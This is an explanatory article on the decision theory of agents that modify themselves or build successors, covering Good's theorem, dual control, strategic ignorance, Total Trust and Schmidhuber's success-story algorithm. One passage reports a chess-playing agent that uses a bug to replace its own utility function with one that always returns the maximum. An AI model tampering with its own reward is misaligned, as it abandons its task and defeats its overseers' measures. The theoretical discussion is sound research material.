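# Why agents that choose their own successors learn and pass on knowledge, and when they do not

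## An agent, its policy and its successors

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions, observes what follows and prefers some outcomes to others. Most of the theory assumes that the agent stays the same until the problem ends. But many agents can influence what acts after them. A program can rewrite its own code, and a research group can build the machine that replaces its current one. Such an agent decides both what to do now and what sort of agent will act later. Since 1967, theorists have used mathematical models to study when it benefits from learning about its surroundings, when it benefits from passing that knowledge on, and when, by its own standards, it would prefer that its successors not learn.

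The Perseverance rover on Mars spent time on a test that only a different machine could use. Between 2021 and August 2023 it ran MOXIE, an instrument that extracts oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the Martian air. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023) puts the total at 122 grams over 16 runs, about what a small dog breathes in ten hours. The rover had no use for the oxygen, but future astronauts might, mostly as rocket propellant for the journey home. The next step would be a full-scale system that also liquefies and stores the gas, not a second MOXIE.

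NASA made that decision for the rover. A rover that decided for itself might or might not have run the test, depending on its goals, how far ahead it looks and what it expects of its successor.

### The basic terms

An imaginary rover, much simpler than Perseverance, collects rock samples. Each morning it drives one of two paths. The old path yields 5 samples a day. The new path, which the rover has not yet tried, yields either 10 a day or none.

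A *history* is the full record of an agent's actions and observations so far, such as "old path, 5 samples; old path, 5 samples". Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a real robot's history contains all the data it has received and emitted, from camera images to motor commands. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including those that never occur. For example, "Take the old path unless the new one has yielded 10" is a policy. In symbols, a policy is a function π: (A × E)* → A, where A is the set of actions, E is the set of observations, and the star stands for sequences of any length. Many authors let the function return probabilities over actions instead of a single action.

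A *belief* assigns probabilities to the next observation, given the history and the action. Suppose the rover believes the new path has a 40% chance of yielding 10 samples every day and a 60% chance of never yielding any. An action's *expected utility* is the average score of its possible outcomes under the agent's goal, weighted by their probabilities. If the goal is to collect samples, the old path has an expected utility of 5 today and the new one has 0.4 × 10 = 4.

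The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, five samples tomorrow count as 4.5 today. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) scores a whole future as u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where each u is the utility of one step. The effective horizon is the number of steps that hold all but a small share of the total weight. If that share is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

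*Exploration* means giving up some immediate reward to take an action partly for what it will reveal. Leike's example is a row of slot machines, where a player can pull the lever with the best average so far or the one with the most uncertain payout. For the rover, trying the new path yields one fewer sample today on average. Tomorrow it can repeat the new path if that yielded 10 samples and return to the old one if not, for an expected 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 samples. Over two days the trial is worth 4 + 7γ and the old path 5 + 5γ, so the trial is better whenever γ is above one half. The difference between 7 and 5 on the second day is the value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from being able to act on an observation.

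A *successor* is the policy or agent that acts next. It may be a rewritten version of the current agent or a separate agent that the current one builds. If a rover runs a trial on day one and a new rover lands overnight to drive on day two, the first rover bears all the losses from the trial, while its successor gets all the benefit.

The word "successor" here covers both a rewritten self and a separate machine. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that the two cases do not differ deeply for an agent inside the world it acts on. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and never has to think about himself, with Emmy, who is part of her own environment and made of the same stuff. Emmy's future self is also part of that environment, so making sure it keeps her goals is much the same task as building a helper that shares them.

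### Learning within a policy

A rover that tries the new path, finds 10 samples and keeps going back has changed its behaviour but not its policy, because the policy already specified what to do after that history.

The same holds for much more elaborate learners, such as Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. The program keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation, corrects an entry after every step, and mostly takes the action with the highest entry. The table changes a great deal over a thousand steps, but the starting table, the correction rule and the history together determine every entry, so the whole procedure is one function from histories to (possibly random) actions. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count Q-learning as self-modification. Some confusion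 arises because textbooks often use "policy" to mean the map from the current situation to an action, which does change as the program learns.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a recent, highly theoretical example. Its agent, AIQI, uses its entire history to forecast how much discounted reward would follow each available action. It acts at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the action with the best forecast. Its forecasts and behaviour improve as evidence comes in, but the one-line definition of its policy never changes.

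A learning agent can also be described as moving through many policies. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) starts from a set of simple base agents and a learning rule that picks one of them for each history. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights is a base agent, and the training method is the learning rule. The paper proves that any agent in any environment can be described "as if" it were searching over base agents in this way, and that infinitely many choices of base agents would work. A Q-learner fits both this description and that of Everitt and colleagues, in which it follows a single policy.

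Self-modifying agents have options that ordinary learning agents lack, even though a reader of Abel and colleagues could also treat a whole series of rewrites as a single policy, one large rule from histories to actions. An ordinary Q-learner has no action that switches off its own correction rule. A self-modifying agent does, because in the formal models each of its actions also specifies the policy that will choose the next one. To choose well, it has to predict what the agent it turns into would do. Self-modification doesn't require editing code. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, since the damage also changes how it will act.

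For an agent with a limited mind, even ordinary learning raises some of the worries that come with creating a successor. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with every hypothesis it will ever need and only reweights them, so it agrees in advance with whatever its later self will conclude from the evidence. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world cannot learn that way, so its actions on Monday may work against its actions on Tuesday.

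### How knowledge reaches a successor

The first rover's findings can affect the second rover's decisions through an inherited history, a stored memory or the second rover's design.

With an inherited history, the successor gets the full record and applies its own policy to it. Theorists like this arrangement because nothing gets lost. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, remembers everything that has happened to it. A real agent's memory, however, is part of its environment, which can therefore alter it, as Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. A record can also be lost with the machine that holds it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of a service for running its Claude models that kept a task's log in the same software container as everything else, so when a container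 failed, the log was lost. The engineers moved the log outside the container, as a list of events that the system only adds to, so that after a crash a fresh copy of the controlling program can fetch it and carry on from the last entry.

A full record is often too long to use, in which case the successor has to rely on a selection. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that, as a result, each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Anthropic's remedy was to have each session leave files and other traces for the next. Its *Memory tool* similarly gives Claude a directory of notes that it can write, revise and delete, and that persists between sessions.

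Someone must decide what to keep before anyone knows what the successor will need. Anthropic's engineers make the same point about summaries, which can cause failures when they permanently omit information that is needed later. If the rover's note reads "new path: no samples" but omits that day's dust storm, its replacement may never try the path again.

Knowledge can also be built into a successor's design, without a record for the successor to consult. MOXIE's makers learned a good deal about designing a more efficient unit, and a later machine could be built using those lessons without storing any of MOXIE's data. Software agents now build some of what they learn into themselves. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models an agent as a frozen language model surrounded by prompts, tools and code, which the agent sometimes has the task of improving based on past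 failures. Each change it adopts also alters the agent that will propose the next one.

I think design is the most fragile of these channels, because a successor cannot easily check a lesson it receives only as a habit.

A lesson of this kind can outlive its usefulness. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, so they built context resets into the controlling program. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this habit, so the resets were no longer needed.

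A change of design can also hurt the successor's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when self-modification moves a learner into a family of possible predictors too large for its data, so that some of them fit the evidence by luck. The predecessor also has to judge the design before it hands over. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that approve a change only after proving something about its results. If such an agent's means of reasoning about its successors are too powerful, they become inconsistent and the agent may accept obviously bad changes, while means that are too weak prevent it from accepting even obviously good ones.

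### Four assumptions

In this version of the invented rover example, a replacement drives on day two and there is no discounting. The trial looks worthwhile only if the replacement inherits the evidence, shares the first rover's goal and chooses without error, and if the first rover's horizon includes day two. The table gives the expected number of samples when all four assumptions hold and when each one fails alone.

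| Case | New path on day one | Old path on day one |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | 4 + 7 = 11 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| The replacement has no record of day one | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| The replacement wants photographs and always takes the new path | 4 + 4 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| The replacement takes the worse-looking path two times in five | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 4.6 = 9.6 |
| Only day one counts | 4 | 5 |

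Any one failure is enough to make the trial a mistake. This depends partly on the numbers. If the new path might yield 100 samples, the trial would be worthwhile even with a fairly clumsy replacement. It would still be a mistake if the record were lost, because the replacement would choose based on the same belief as before.

This assumes the chance of the larger yield is about one in 25, so that the trial still loses one sample on average. The trial would then be worthwhile with a replacement that errs up to about a third of the time, compared with a quarter under the numbers in the table.

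An agent and its successor can have different goals even when both are the same machine. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always returns the maximum. The later version has the same memories and skill but no reason to play well. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) examines errors in agents that can rewrite themselves but do not reason perfectly.

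The horizon is the easiest of the four to overlook because it is part of the first agent's goal, not a feature of the successor. Leike's definitions allow an agent with a finite horizon, which gives no weight to what happens after a certain date. If that date is the rover's last day of operation, the rover would have no reason to run a test like MOXIE's, however complete the record or capable the replacement.

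## From 1967: when evidence is worth gathering for a later self

The first rover lost one sample on average by running its trial, so it had to weigh that loss against how much the result would help its replacement. Suppose instead that the result were free. An orbiter has photographed the new path, and the rover only has to decide whether its replacement should see the picture before driving. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the British statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility and chooses for itself never expects to do worse by taking in free evidence before it chooses.

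Ramsey gave a proof before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* finds another early version in a neglected 1931 paper. Later writers mostly start from Good.

### Good's theorem

An agent must choose one action from a finite set. It assigns a probability p to each possible state of the world, and E_p(f) is the expected utility of action f under those probabilities. Before choosing, it can learn the answer to a question such as "Will it rain?", where exactly one possible answer is true in each state. When it learns an answer A, it *conditionalises*, which means it replaces p with p(·|A), the probabilities it already held on the supposition that A is true.

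1. An agent that chooses now takes the action with the highest expected utility. Call that action f*. Choosing now is worth E_p(f*).
2. The expected utility of f* is the average of its expected utilities under the different answers, weighted by how likely each answer is: E_p(f*) = Σ p(A) · E_p(·|A)(f*).
3. An agent that has learned A takes whichever action is best given A. Since f* is still available, the best action is worth at least as much as f*: max_f E_p(·|A)(f) ≥ E_p(·|A)(f*).
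4. Multiplying both sides by p(A) and adding up over all the answers gives Σ p(A) · max_f E_p(·|A)(f) ≥ E_p(f*).

The left side of the last line is the value of learning the answer before choosing. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the answer is.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, sum up the proof as showing that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. In their example, a fair coin selects one of two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble drawn is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without knowing the urn, the agent bets and expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it can find out the urn first, it bets only if the urn is black and expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. If the agent learns that the urn is white, its expected gain falls from 1 to 0, but the theorem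 concerns its expectation before it looks.

Information can require no money or time and still not be "free" in the sense used here. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. The reader can find out beforehand who the villain is, but rationally declines. Schwarz counts this as a counterexample to the theorem. Bradley and Steele would say that the information was never free, because knowing the villain makes the novel worth less.

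Good's argument does not model time. Graves (1989) separates two questions that Good treated as one: whether to use evidence already in hand, and whether to acquire evidence for a later choice. In the second case, an earlier agent decides to gather evidence and a later one acts, and the proof assumes a good deal about the later agent. The table restates each assumption as a condition on a successor.

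| What the proof takes for granted | What that requires of a successor |
|---|---|
| The chooser learns the true answer | The result reaches the successor intact |
| It conditionalises, and was certain beforehand that it would | The successor concludes from the result what its predecessor would have concluded |
| Its utilities stay fixed | The successor has the same goal |
| It maximises expected utility under a single set of probabilities | The successor's beliefs are definite enough to rank its options, and it picks the best |
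| Learning leaves the options and outcomes as they were | The successor has the same options, and each is worth as much as before |
| The state of the world does not depend on the action | The facts in question do not depend on what the successor does |

According to Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, Good pointed out in 1974 that his argument fails when one person decides whether *someone else* should learn more before choosing. The other person may start from different probabilities and so draw a conclusion that the first person thinks is wrong. An agent that builds a separate successor is in the same position as the first person.

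### Paying for a result that may not arrive

Gathering evidence usually requires a sacrifice, often by the predecessor. If all the yields in the two rovers' choice are divided by ten, the safe option yields 0.5 at every step, and the risky one yields either 1 at every step (with probability 0.4) or 0 at every step.

As before, staying safe yields 1.0 over the two steps. Testing the risky option first yields 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 if the successor has the result and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 if it does not.

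Now let the result reach the successor with probability q. Testing yields

0.4 + 0.7q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.9 + 0.2q,

which exceeds 1.0 only when q is above 0.5. The 0.2 is the value of the information to a successor that has it, and the test costs 0.1 in lost reward at the first step. Discounting works in the same way as a leaky record. With a discount factor γ, the test pays only when q × γ is above 0.5, so a predecessor that halves the value of tomorrow's reward has no more reason to test than one that expects half its records to vanish.

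A longer future lowers the threshold. Suppose there are three steps, and the successor makes the last two choices and stays safe if it has no result. Testing then yields 1.4 + 0.4q and staying safe yields 1.5, so testing is better if q exceeds 0.25. But if a successor that finds no record would run the test itself and reliably keep the result, the predecessor can expect 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6 from staying safe and 1.5 + 0.3q from testing at once. The threshold then rises to one third, because the predecessor has less reason to test when its successor can do so later.

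In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the right rule to draw from Good is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, rather than to "look before you leap". Looking, they think, is rational only as a way of doing this. By this rule, it is not rational to run a test whose result never reaches the successor, however much the predecessor learns from it.

### Dual control

In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum studied the same problem in machines. His controllers had to steer a system while still learning how it responds, a task he called dual control. Similarly, a driver in an unfamiliar hire car might tap the brakes on an empty road, losing a moment to learn how hard to press when it matters. Feldbaum called such actions probing. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) identifies his problem with what researchers now call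 the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

Many controllers learn from whatever data they happen to receive but never probe to get better data. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a common type, the certainty-equivalent controller, which replaces each unknown quantity with its current best estimate and acts as if the estimate were true. In the two-option example, it estimates the risky payoff at 0.4, which is less than the safe payoff of 0.5. It would therefore take the safe option for all thousand steps, because taking that option gives it no data that would change its estimate. Testing the risky option once at the start would lower the expected payoff on that step by 0.1 but bring an expected gain of almost 200.

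Feldbaum's controller takes account of future observations as well as past ones. It uses dynamic programming, which starts with the last decision and works backwards. In the example, the expected reward at the second step is 0.7 if the controller has tested the risky option and 0.5 if it has not. Adding the first step's rewards gives 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 for testing and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for not testing, so the controller tests. Testing has the higher total only because the 0.7 assumes that the second choice will depend on the test result. If the plan fixes the second choice at "safe", the total for testing falls to 0.9 and the controller does not test.

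The method is hard to use on real problems because a full plan needs a decision for every possible result of every action at every step, and the number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally intractable, and control engineers have worked on approximations in the decades since Feldbaum.

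Researchers have also looked for cases in which probing is unnecessary. An action has a *dual effect* if it influences both the state of the system and how uncertain the controller will be later. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in the 1970s that a certainty-equivalent controller is optimal exactly when its actions have no dual effect on the spread of its later estimation errors. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof and gave a system in which actions change how much the controller will learn, but the certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal. So an agent may be able to influence what its later self will know and still have no reason to act differently. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) continues work on the problem.

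### Strategic ignorance

An agent whose priorities shift over time cannot rely on its later decisions as a dual controller can, because a dual controller plans all of its decisions itself, for one purpose. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model a consumer with time-inconsistent preferences, who may enjoy a good now that affects their welfare later. The consumer can learn how large the later effect is through free sampling, but sometimes stops before learning everything.

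For example, a successor will decide tomorrow whether to take a benefit of 1 that causes a later loss of either 1.5 or 3, with equal chance. Today its predecessor decides whether the successor will know the size of the loss. Both the benefit and the loss are in the predecessor's future, and it weighs them equally. The successor is impatient and counts only half of any loss that comes after its choice.

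| What the successor knows | Cost as it counts it | Its choice | Value to the predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average cost 2.25) | 1.125 | Abstains | 0 |
| The cost is 1.5 | 0.75 | Takes the benefit | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| The cost is 3 | 1.5 | Abstains | 0 |

An uninformed successor abstains, which is worth 0 to the predecessor. An informed one indulges when the cost is low, so its expected value to the predecessor is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.25. The predecessor would abstain at either cost, so by its standards the information cannot improve the decision. The predecessor would therefore give up as much as 0.25 to keep the successor uninformed, even though the successor reasons perfectly well and nobody has deceived it.

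Whether the predecessor wants its successor to learn depends on the odds. If the lower cost has a probability of 0.8, the average cost is 1.8. An uninformed successor counts that as 0.9 and takes the benefit, for a value to the predecessor of −0.8. An informed one abstains when the cost is 3, which improves the value to −0.4, so here the predecessor wants it to learn. The predecessor starts to prefer learning when the probability of the lower cost passes two thirds. Carrillo and Mariotti find something similar in their fuller model, where the consumer stops sampling at some beliefs and not at others. They treat the consumer at each moment as a separate player in a game and show that outcomes with strategic ignorance leave all of these players better off than complete learning would.

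This happens only because the agent cannot commit itself. If the predecessor could bind its successor to abstain, it would have nothing to fear from the successor's learning the cost. (Work from 2024 takes up successors built not to act on some of what they learn.)

People also avoid information so that they can indulge themselves. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports that 58% of subjects in an experiment with restaurant-style meals chose to ignore free information about calories, and that those at risk then ate significantly more. The paper explains this ignorance as an excuse that lets a present-biased eater feel less guilt. This reason is nearly the opposite of the one in Carrillo and Mariotti's model, where ignorance restrains the impatient self.

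### Successors that draw different conclusions

A shared goal does not guarantee that learning helps. Some agents have only a range of probabilities for an event, and evidence can widen that range. Bradley and Steele change their urn example so that ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten in each, in unknown proportions. A coin toss decides which urn to draw from. The overall chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet that wins 3 or loses 1 is worth 1, as before. But once the agent learns which urn the coin picked, whichever it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Statisticians call this effect dilation.

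What the agent does next depends on its decision rule. If it follows a cautious rule that judges each option by its worst expected value, it will refuse the bet after learning and get 0. It can foresee this, so it will pay anything less than 1 to stay ignorant and take the bet now. Bradley and Steele count this against the rule. They prefer a more permissive rule that excludes only dominated options, and they prove that it never *requires* an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. The permissive rule still allows an agent to do so, but they report that no other rule for imprecise probabilities does better in this respect. A predecessor with imprecise beliefs therefore has some reason to worry that a cautious successor will be too cautious once it knows more.

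Neth keeps precise probabilities but drops another assumption of Good's proof, that the agent is certain it will conditionalise. The proof needs this certainty even if the agent will in fact conditionalise. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, since how one will respond to evidence is an empirical matter, and a stroke or a familiar fallacy could interfere. The same applies to AI agents and anything else with a physical body that can malfunction.

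His first example involves Ann, who knows that a coin is fair and may bet on its second toss. A bet on heads or tails wins $1 if right and loses $2 if wrong, so she would rather not bet. She can look at the first toss before deciding. It does not affect the second, but she thinks there is a small chance ε that seeing it will make her fall for the gambler's fallacy and become 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Looking therefore has an expected value of −ε/2 dollars, so she should not look.

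In the second example the first toss is informative because the coin has an unknown bias. Ann thinks the second toss has a two-thirds chance of matching the first. If she updates correctly, she will take a modest bet (win $1 or lose $1) worth a third of a dollar. If she reads too much into the first toss, she will take a reckless bet (win $2 or lose $10) worth −$2. If ε is the chance that she reads too much into it, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε is above one seventh. Neth makes the overconfident Ann 90% sure, but at 90% the two bets look equally good to her, so she has to be slightly more than 90% sure to prefer the reckless one. This does not change the one-seventh threshold.

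Neth argues that the examples apply to rational agents too, even though the gambler's fallacy is irrational. Ann may never commit it. She only has good evidence that she might, perhaps because all her friends have, and it would be odd to call her irrational for taking that evidence into account. He thinks ordinary people reason this way when they decline to check their investments every day, for fear of reading too much into small movements.

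He also proves more generally that if an agent gives *any* positive probability to not conditionalising, there is some set of options for which it should refuse free information. The proof assumes that the agent's lapses are unrelated to which option is actually best. This excludes, for example, a clairvoyant who departs from conditionalising because she senses the next toss, and who is no worse off for it. Such an agent should still accept free information in some cases. In the second example, Ann should look if she thinks a lapse is unlikely.

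In the two-option example, misreading a result is worse than losing it, because a successor with no result takes the safe option, while one that misreads a failure takes an option that yields no reward. Suppose the result always reaches the successor, but the successor mistakes a success for a failure, or a failure for a success, with probability ε. Its expected reward at the second step is 0.7 − 0.5ε. The test is then worth running only if ε is below 0.2, whereas with no misreading it would be worth running even if the result were lost almost half the time. If ε were above 0.4, the predecessor should keep the result from its successor even if the test had sacrificed no reward.

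### When to trust a better-informed self

A predecessor needs some standard for when a successor's beliefs are good enough. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes one that applies to any expert, including one's own later self. It suggests that to defer to an expert is to prefer that the expert's probabilities settle *every* decision one might face, which it compares to giving someone power of attorney. Under this condition, called Value, the deferring agent must expect at least as much utility from the choices the expert's probabilities recommend as from any option it could fix in advance, for each possible set of options. Good's inequality is the special case in which the expert is the agent itself after conditionalising.

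Philosophers had tried simpler standards. The best known, Reflection, requires an agent who learns the expert's probabilities to adopt them exactly. It fails if the expert is unsure what its own probabilities are, because an agent who has just learned them is sure, and so already disagrees with the expert. A revised version, New Reflection, requires the agent to adopt the probabilities the expert would have if it also learned its current ones. This is much too weak. It permits deference to an expert that always gives 80% to the false one of two hypotheses, because that expert could work out which is true if it learned its own probabilities. Yet anyone who let this expert place an even bet for them would lose every time.

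Dorst and colleagues show that Value is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as a profit or a number of samples, and let t be any threshold. Write E_π(X) for the predecessor's estimate of X and E(X) for the successor's, whatever that proves to be. Then the predecessor totally trusts the successor if, for every X and t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If the predecessor learns only that its successor's estimate is at least 10, its own estimate should become at least 10. It does not have to match the successor's exact estimate, so the condition allows the successor to be unsure of itself.

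The condition has to cover estimates of quantities as well as the probabilities of single events. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possible states, to which the predecessor assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The predecessor trusts the expert's probability for every event, even conditional on other events. One option pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three states. The expert would prefer this option to getting nothing, whatever probabilities it turned out to have, but the predecessor expects the option to lose 0.26 and so would not want the expert to decide.

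Total Trust can also be described in terms of accuracy. An agent totally trusts an expert if and only if it expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every reasonable measure. This equivalence holds only if many measures count as reasonable, and Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers accept only one.

Ann fails the Total Trust test in both of Neth's examples. If she hears only that her later self is at least 90% sure of tails on the second toss of the fair coin, her own probability for tails remains one half. The successor that sometimes misreads its test result also fails, at any error rate ε above zero. At ε = 0.1, it will sometimes be certain that the risky option pays, and on hearing this the predecessor should put the chance at only about 86%. Testing is still worthwhile at that error rate, with a total of 1.05 against 1.0 without it. The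 successor can fail Total Trust even though testing is worthwhile here, because Total Trust covers every decision the successor could face. For example, when certain that the risky option pays, it would accept a bet that wins 1 if the option pays and loses 100 if it does not, while its predecessor would expect a large loss from that bet.

For most purposes a predecessor needs only local trust, which concerns the decisions its successor will actually make. The online post *Local Trust* gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster who is a little overconfident. When she announces a 75% chance of rain, our best estimate is 70%. Letting her decide is still better than deciding without her, though hearing her forecast and adjusting it would be better still. A predecessor usually can't make that adjustment, because it has to choose whether to delegate before it knows what its successor will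 believe, and it may not be there afterward.

Complete trust in the impatient successor's beliefs would not have helped. Once informed, that successor estimates the cost exactly right, and its predecessor has every reason to adopt the estimate, but the predecessor still does not want the successor to choose. The expert in *Deference Done Better* supplies only probabilities, and the utilities remain those of the agent that defers. So Total Trust restores Good's result for a successor that shares its predecessor's goal and acts on it. The predecessor must also be able to tell that its successor meets these conditions, which is surprisingly hard for agents that accept a successor only after proving something about it.

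## 1990s to 2003: judging a self-modification by everything that follows it

To apply Good's theorem or Total Trust, a predecessor must already have probabilities for what its successor will believe and do. A program that rewrites parts of itself more or less at random usually has none. It can still try a rewrite, measure the reward that follows, and restore the old version if the reward is too low. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a method of this kind in the 1990s. In 2003 he proposed a machine that instead changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making.

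Both methods have to handle changes whose benefits come late. Some rewrites produce no reward directly but improve the agent's later rewrites, and a test that measured reward over only the next few steps would reject them.

### Policies that change themselves

*Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) uses "policy" for the parts of a learner that can change, and "learning algorithm" for anything that changes them. A policy is *self-modifying* if it includes changeable parts of the learning algorithm itself. "Policy" here has a narrower meaning than a rule for every possible history. The part that changes is a table of numbers, which governs how the agent acts until an instruction alters it.

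*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a working version. Its program has 50 cells, each holding a set of probabilities instead of fixed code. When the machine reaches a cell, it draws a number according to those probabilities and reads it as an instruction or part of one. Most of the seven instructions do arithmetic or move numbers around. One of them, IncProb, raises the probability of a chosen number in a chosen cell by 15% and rescales the rest. All the probabilities start out equal, so at first the agent acts and modifies itself at random.

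Because IncProb is an ordinary instruction, it can make itself more likely or change where in the program it tends to act. Learning and learning how to learn therefore use the same mechanism. No probability can fall below 0.001, so such an agent can never completely stop its later selves from trying something different.

### The success-story algorithm

Most random changes to a program do harm, so the agent needs a way to remove the harmful ones. The success-story algorithm does this using the agent's record of reward.

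1. At a checkpoint, the algorithm records the time and the total reward so far. Before each change that follows, it saves a copy of whatever the change will overwrite.
2. At the next evaluation, it works out the average reward per step since the latest checkpoint and since the one before. If there is no earlier checkpoint, it uses the start of the agent's life.
3. If the average since the latest checkpoint is higher, the changes stay and the algorithm records a new checkpoint.
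4. If not, it restores the saved copies, deletes that checkpoint and repeats the comparison with those that remain.

Let R(t) be the total reward up to step t, and let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the surviving checkpoints in order. After an evaluation they satisfy

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

The average since the first surviving change must exceed the lifetime average, and the average since each later change must exceed the average since the change before it.

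Suppose an agent changed its policy at steps 400 and 700, when its total reward was 20 and 50.

| Average reward per step | At step 1,000 (total 100) | At step 1,500 (total 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole life | 100/1,000 = 0.100 | 120/1,500 = 0.080 |
| Since the change at step 400 | 80/600 = 0.133 | 100/1,100 = 0.091 |
| Since the change at step 700 | 50/300 = 0.167 | 70/800 = 0.0875 |

At step 1,000 the averages rise from each row to the next, so the algorithm keeps both changes. The next 500 steps add only 20 to the total reward. By step 1,500 the average since step 700 is below the average since step 400, so the algorithm undoes the later change. It keeps the earlier change because the average since step 400 (0.091) is still above the average since the start (0.080).

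The average since step 400 combines the steps from 400 to 700 with those after 700, so it must lie between the averages for those two periods. The change made at step 700 therefore survives exactly when the agent has earned more per step since then than the 30/300 = 0.1 it earned between steps 400 and 700. The change met this condition at step 1,000, when the average since step 700 was 0.167, but not at step 1,500, when it was 0.0875.

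The average for an early change covers all the reward that came after it, including any that later changes brought in. Suppose the change at step 400 only made useful changes more likely, and reward kept arriving at the old rate of 0.05 per step. By step 700 the total would be 35, and an evaluation then would undo the change because the rate had not risen. But if the evaluation happens at step 1,000 instead, another change at step 700 can raise the rate to 0.167 before then. The algorithm then judges the two changes as one batch. Together they have brought in 65 in 600 steps, or 0.108 per step, so both stay because this is above the lifetime average of 0.085.

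The agent partly controls this timing, because another of its instructions closes a batch of changes and sets how many rewards must arrive before the next evaluation. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, an earlier report on the method, points out that the minimum probabilities keep the expected delay finite, so an agent cannot escape evaluation by never closing a batch. Delay also lowers the average on which the batch will be judged, since more time passes.

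### The experiments

The most detailed maze results come from learners that did not rewrite their own learning method. Schmidhuber and colleagues began with Levin search, which tries candidate programs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. In a maze of 39 by 38 squares, the agent could sense only whether the way ahead and the squares to its left and right were free. Levin search found a shortest path of 127 steps after about 97 million trial steps. Two versions of Q-learning with similarly limited information never reached the goal in a billion steps, although a version that was always given its position needed only about 695,000.

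The experimenters tested the success-story algorithm in a smaller maze, 23 by 23. The learner had to find four goals in ten successive rounds, then five, six and finally seven, each goal farther from the start than the last. Whenever Levin search found a program that reached a goal, the learner raised the probabilities of that program's instructions. The experimenters ran the learner with and without the algorithm. They also compared learners that kept their knowledge when goals were added with learners that started afresh. The table gives the total number of steps, with the learning rate tuned for each version.

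| | Knowledge kept | Knowledge erased |
|---|---|---|
| Without the success-story algorithm | 1,820,000 | 1,670,000 |
| With it | 873,000 | 1,050,000 |

Inherited knowledge sped up the learner if outdated parts were removed, but otherwise slowed it down. For example, after the fifth goal, the learner's probabilities favoured one short solution so heavily that it struggled to find the sixth goal. As time passed without reward, the averages fell, and the algorithm undid enough changes to make other programs likely again. At the end of the run, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

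Even with the algorithm, the learner that kept its knowledge did worse in the last round with each set of goals than the one that started afresh. It needed 9,920 steps in all, compared with 6,230. Old solutions helped it find an acceptable route to a new goal but made the best route harder to find.

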